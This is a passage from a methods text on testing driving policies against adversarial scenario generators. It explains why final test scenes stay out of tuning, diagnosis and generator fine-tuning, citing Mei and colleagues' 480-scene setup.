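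### Keeping the final test out of the search

This search is a form of tuning, so scoring every version on the final test scenes would make them an unfair test of the chosen version. The tester should do all the diagnosis on validation scenes, with attacks generated for those scenes, and run the final test only once, on a retrained copy of the chosen version. If the policy fails again, further repairs need a new test set, because the tester now knows how the policy performs on the old one.

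The attack generator and any reference drivers need the same separation between training and test scenes. Mei and colleagues' solvability figures are consistent with 32 candidate paths for each of their 480 scenes, including the 98 test scenes. Counting unsolvable paths in the test scenes does no harm. But if those scenes also supplied pairs for fine-tuning the generator, it had adapted to the test roads before it attacked the policies there, and the results under attack would not come from fully held-out scenes.
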